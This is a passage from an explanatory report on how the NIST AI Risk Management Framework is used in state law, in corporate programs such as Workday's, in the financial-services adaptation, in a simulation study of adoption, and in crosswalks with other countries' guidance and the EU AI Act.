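The effect on the required program would probably have been small. Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination in its own statute, which NIST cannot change, and the AI RMF was only one of several considerations. Without Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, the attorney general could no longer cite NIST to criticize a firm for having a homogeneous review team, but could still criticize it for not testing its software.

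The affirmative defense was more sensitive to edits, because one of its conditions was compliance with the latest version. If NIST had deleted an outcome, a defendant would have had one fewer to prove. Texas defendants would likewise have less to prove if NIST shortened the Generative AI Profile. Switching to "super intelligence" in the title could also cause trouble, because HB 149 quotes the profile's name. A court would probably accept a renamed edition as the most recent version, but the "successor document" wording in the congressional bills avoids the question.

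Some people object on principle to latest-version clauses because they delegate lawmaking. Texas voters elect their legislature but have no comparable control over NIST, which answers to the president. Companies also cannot know what next year's standard will require. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 10-1235* requires any state agency that incorporates an outside standard into a rule to specify that the rule excludes later amendments and editions, so the August draft rules cite web accessibility guidelines by version and date. In 2024, however, the legislature gave NIST an open-ended role that a state agency could not have given it by rule.

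The usual reply is that a fixed version becomes outdated, which is a real problem with AI. The Generative AI Profile is already dated, and a legislature that meets for a few months a year will not keep up. These statutes also let companies use other frameworks, and legislators can amend a law if they dislike what NIST has done. The reply is fairly convincing when the framework is used as a yardstick, since a court can give a bad revision little weight, but it is weaker when the framework is used as a defense, because a revision by NIST can change who escapes liability in Texas.

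Colorado's securities law contains a compromise. *C.R.S. Section 11-51-202*, as published by Public.Law, refers to the federal Investment Advisers Act as it stood on April 30, 1998. Later federal amendments can apply only through a set process that gives the state 90 days to open its own rule-making proceeding. A similar clause for the AI RMF would let a state adopt NIST's improvements while giving its officials time to examine a politically motivated deletion.

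## How companies and other countries align with it

A company that has no federal contracts and does no business in Texas can still advertise that it "aligns with" the AI RMF. Alignment is a claim that an organization's practices, or a government's rules, match the framework. NIST does not police the word, so it can refer to any of these:

- a mention of the AI RMF in a policy or a statement of support
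- a completed crosswalk, which is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another
- an assessment by an outside firm
- a decision that came out differently because of the framework, such as a product that the company delayed or dropped

Companies can mention the framework with almost no effort. The best evidence that it matters inside an organization would be a decision that changed because of it, but companies have little reason to publicize such changes.

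### One company's program

Workday sells personnel and finance software to more than 10,000 organizations. On its *Responsible AI Practices* web page, the company describes itself as "guided by" frameworks such as the AI RMF. Its chief technology officer also praises the framework in a collection of supportive statements that NIST publishes.

A case study on NIST's website, Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, has more detail. The company worked in three steps:

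1. The privacy and data engineering team compared the AI RMF with the internal controls that Workday already had. It noted which controls matched which categories and subcategories, and which areas needed work.
2. A group from several departments wrote new guidelines for responsible AI and changed how Workday rates the risk of a product. It also drew on the company's ethics principles and a NIST publication about bias.
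3. The product, responsible AI, legal and privacy teams wrote down their roles and how they would communicate about AI risk.

Workday also set up an advisory board that includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers. The board approves additions to the program and handles difficult cases. Front-line AI developers and the governance teams now have separate reporting lines. This probably matters more than the paperwork, because a reviewer who answers to a product's manager will find it hard to stop the product. Workday wrote a questionnaire for assessing AI tools that it buys.

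These are real organizational changes, but the case study has no example of a product that Workday altered or dropped as a result. It is also Workday's own account. The company took part in every stage of the framework's development and uses the framework to show enterprise customers that its governance is rigorous. NIST states in *Use Cases* that it does not validate or endorse any organization's approach.

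Workday then paid two outside firms to assess its AI program, as Allen reported in June 2025 in *Workday Sets the Standard for Responsible AI with Dual Governance Accreditations*. According to Workday, the cybersecurity firm Coalfire evaluated its AI processes against the AI RMF, and Schellman certified its program to ISO/IEC 42001. Dayforce, which also sells personnel software, announced the same two credentials in *Trustworthy AI* (2026).

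Schellman could check Workday against the requirements of a standard, but the NIST framework has no official pass mark, so somebody had to choose the criteria for Coalfire's attestation. Workday's announcement did not include them. To understand what the attestation means, a customer would have to ask which subcategories Coalfire examined, what evidence it saw and what would have counted as a failure.

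### The financial-services version

Banks and insurers have tried to make the framework specific enough to check whether a company is following it. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released on February 19, 2026. More than 100 financial institutions contributed to it. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*, it adapts the AI RMF and supports the president's AI Action Plan. That plan also ordered the pending revision of the AI RMF.

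The financial version of the framework adds 230 control objectives below NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* calls this level a "fourth tier". Each objective describes a policy, process or operational step that should reduce a risk.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) shows how the FS AI RMF turns one NIST subcategory, Govern 1.1, into specific steps. Under Govern 1.1, an organization understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. Under control objective GV-1.1.1, it identifies the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, incorporates them into its policies and operations, and verifies that it still complies when they change. A reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. A bank's auditor can check for such evidence much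 more easily than judge whether the bank "understands" the law.

A bank does not start with all 230. It fills in a questionnaire about matters such as the business impact of its AI, its use of outside vendors and the sensitivity of its data, and the answers place it in one of four stages. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* gives the number of objectives for each stage:

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives |
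|---|---|---|
| Initial | Very limited | 21 |
| Minimal | Low-risk tasks | 126 |
| Evolving | Some high-risk applications | 193 |
| Embedded | Throughout the organization | 230 |

The number of objectives to consider rises sharply from the lowest level to the next, Minimal, which has 126. A credit union that uses AI only for noncritical internal tasks would probably count as Minimal. Institutions answer the questionnaire themselves, so this increase gives them a reason to understate their use of AI.

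The financial version also puts more emphasis on governance than the original does. Measure is the longest function in NIST's Core, but Govern is the longest in the financial version, with 81 control objectives. Measure has 59, Map has 47 and Manage has 43. Banks already have large compliance departments, and most of the extra detail covers the kind of work those departments do.

The Treasury did not make any of this mandatory. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls the document "soft law", and the firm expects it to come up in bank examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations even where no regulator formally adopts it. That is plausible, because the document gives examiners a list of questions to ask about AI. KPMG, which helped write the financial version and sells services for applying it, describes it as a supplement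 to existing risk management and cautions that its examples do not guarantee that a bank meets regulators' expectations.

It also covers the whole enterprise and, as *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) points out, does not prescribe what to do for an individual use case. A bank could meet every applicable objective and still have to work out whether a particular lending assistant is safe to deploy.

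### Does using it change decisions?

KPMG notes that many organizations believe they align with NIST's principles, but that gaps appear when they apply the principles to large language models. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examined a similar problem by simulation, using the language model GPT-5.5 to play employees of a lender who were trying to use the AI RMF.

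Each prompt gave the model the framework and one of four roles: enterprise executive, line executive, middle manager or system owner. It also assigned one of two AI systems. One was a conventional machine-learning model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was a "copilot", a language model that assists the people who assess applications. Finally, the prompt described one of three hard cases:

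- a borderline adverse lending decision with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a protected class, with no clear source or person accountable
- gradual changes in how staff use the system, with too much reliance on it

That makes 24 combinations. The researchers generated five answers to each, 120 in total, and a language model scored every answer against a fixed rubric.

All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, turning the AI RMF into tasks for that role and identifying who was responsible for what. Only 57 got full marks for "governance value", which required the work to improve the organization's ability to notice a problem, decide about it or correct it. Writing a policy or building a dashboard was not enough. Plausible risk reduction also required a concrete mechanism to make harm less likely or less severe, and only 22 answers had one.

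Governance value depended heavily on the assigned role. The enterprise executive achieved it in 30 of 30 answers, the line executive in 18, the middle manager in 6 and the system owner in 3. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority rather than better reasoning. A system owner may be the first to see that staff are copying the copilot's conclusions, but may have no power to suspend the copilot.

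The type of AI system mattered in another way. The scorer also judged "structural fit", which is roughly whether the framework was aimed at the thing that actually produces the risk. The results for each combination of system and case, out of 20 answers, were:

| System and hard case | Governance value | Full structural fit | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weak justification | 8 | 20 | 6 |
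| Scoring model, apparent disparity | 13 | 20 | 8 |
| Scoring model, changed use | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Copilot, weak justification | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Copilot, apparent disparity | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Copilot, changed use | 7 | 16 | 0 |

Governance value was about as common for the copilot (30 of 60 answers) as for the scoring model (27 of 60), but risk reduction was less common for the copilot (5 answers) than for the scoring model (17). A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and override records that a lender can monitor and adjust. Much of the copilot's risk comes from how people read its output and how much they trust it, which is harder to measure and correct. The disparity case did best for both systems, probably because everyone at a lender recognizes a fair-lending problem.

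The study's design nearly guaranteed some of these results. The scorer treated risk reduction as a further step after governance value, so it is unsurprising that no answer achieved risk reduction without governance value. Governance value depended largely on reaching someone with authority, and the prompts gave executives that authority from the start. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the AI RMF, so it can show where answers that used the framework fell short, but not whether the framework helped.

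The scores also do not predict what real employees would do, as Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge. They studied one industry and two stylized systems with an unvalidated rubric, and they recommend repeating the test with people and several raters. They consider the simulation generous in one respect, because the model knew unusually well who held which job. It may be harsh in another, because a single written answer cannot capture how a real middle manager can keep arguing with the boss for months. The work received funding from an institute that NIST and the National Science Foundation support, so its rather unflattering findings do not come from a rival of NIST.

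There is little evidence from real organizations. Simons and Broniatowski cite a 2025 article by Kolo as evidence of a gap between mid-sized enterprises' awareness of the framework and their adoption of it, and suggest that missing lines of authority may explain it. A percentage of companies that "use" the AI RMF would be hard to interpret without the sample and the wording of the question, because a firm that only mentions the framework on its website and a firm that has reorganized its reporting lines could both answer yes.

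### How a crosswalk works

Other governments have mostly used crosswalks to connect their own guidance to the AI RMF. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, compares the framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It lists 39 topics from NIST's Playbook, along with the subcategories the Playbook links to each one. Japan identified the sections of its guidelines that address each topic, and a final column describes similarities and differences.

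Matched items can differ in content, as the row on "Decommission", or retiring an AI system, shows. The Playbook links this topic to Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, and Japan matched it to two items in an appendix for businesses that use AI. NIST emphasizes having procedures and responsible people for shutting a system down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to disclose to stakeholders once the service has ended. A company could therefore notify its customers properly without having a plan for the shutdown itself.

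That row at least includes an explanation of the difference, but for 33 of the 39 topics the crosswalk has only the comment "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means there are no major conceptual differences, though smaller ones may exist.

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 has no column for differences. Workday credits it to NIST, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider. The table uses the final draft of the standard rather than the published version. The copy that NIST hosts matches Govern 1.7, on retiring systems, to an item called "AI system operation and monitoring". Measure 3.3 calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes, but it is matched to items on documentation for users, external reporting and communication of incidents, and none of their titles mentions appeals.

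Singapore's crosswalks connect the AI RMF to AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems. The October 2023 crosswalk matches the whole Govern 1 category to items under nine headings that range from transparency to data governance, a coarser comparison than the subcategory-level tables (NIST, 2023). Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* traces the crosswalk to a partnership between the U.S. and Singaporean governments on growth and innovation. Singapore also produced a crosswalk for the Generative AI Profile, which NIST (2025) published in May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked the order behind the profile. In December 2024, a South Korean body supplied a crosswalk between the AI RMF and its own guidebook.

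The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Singapore crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. But NIST warns on its list of crosswalks that listing one does not imply that NIST endorses it or that either document fully covers the other. A crosswalk can save a company from writing the same impact assessment twice, though the company still has to read both texts.

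### Influence without legal recognition

The framework has influenced how other countries discuss AI risk. Its vocabulary gives officials a common reference, and NIST says it has been translated into several languages, including Japanese and Arabic. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, describes it as non-binding in its policy database entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The Cyber Risk Institute has asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to cite the AI RMF and the financial version in its guidance on AI.

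The crosswalks with Japan and Singapore do not give companies legal credit for following the NIST framework. That would require a rule that attaches a consequence to compliance, such as the legal defense in Texas law.

Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets a European "harmonized standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The AI RMF is not a harmonized standard, so following it creates no presumption, and neither does a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman warns that crosswalks can mislead readers on this point, because tables that line up the three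 documents make them look interchangeable.

In January 2023, NIST compared its characteristics of trustworthy AI with the proposed EU AI Act, but the EU did not adopt the final text until June 2024. A company can still reuse some of its work on the NIST framework for the Act. For example, a test report written for the framework's Measure function could support the technical documentation that the Act requires. Dhiman proposes keeping a single body of evidence for both purposes.

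A company can set its own risk tolerance under the AI RMF but not under the EU AI Act. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and its list of high-risk uses includes employment and the assessment of creditworthiness. Dhiman reports that the duties for these uses will apply from December 2, 2027, after EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. A vendor that sells hiring software in Europe will then have to meet the Act's requirements for data, logging, human oversight and accuracy, even if an outside firm has attested that the vendor follows the AI RMF.
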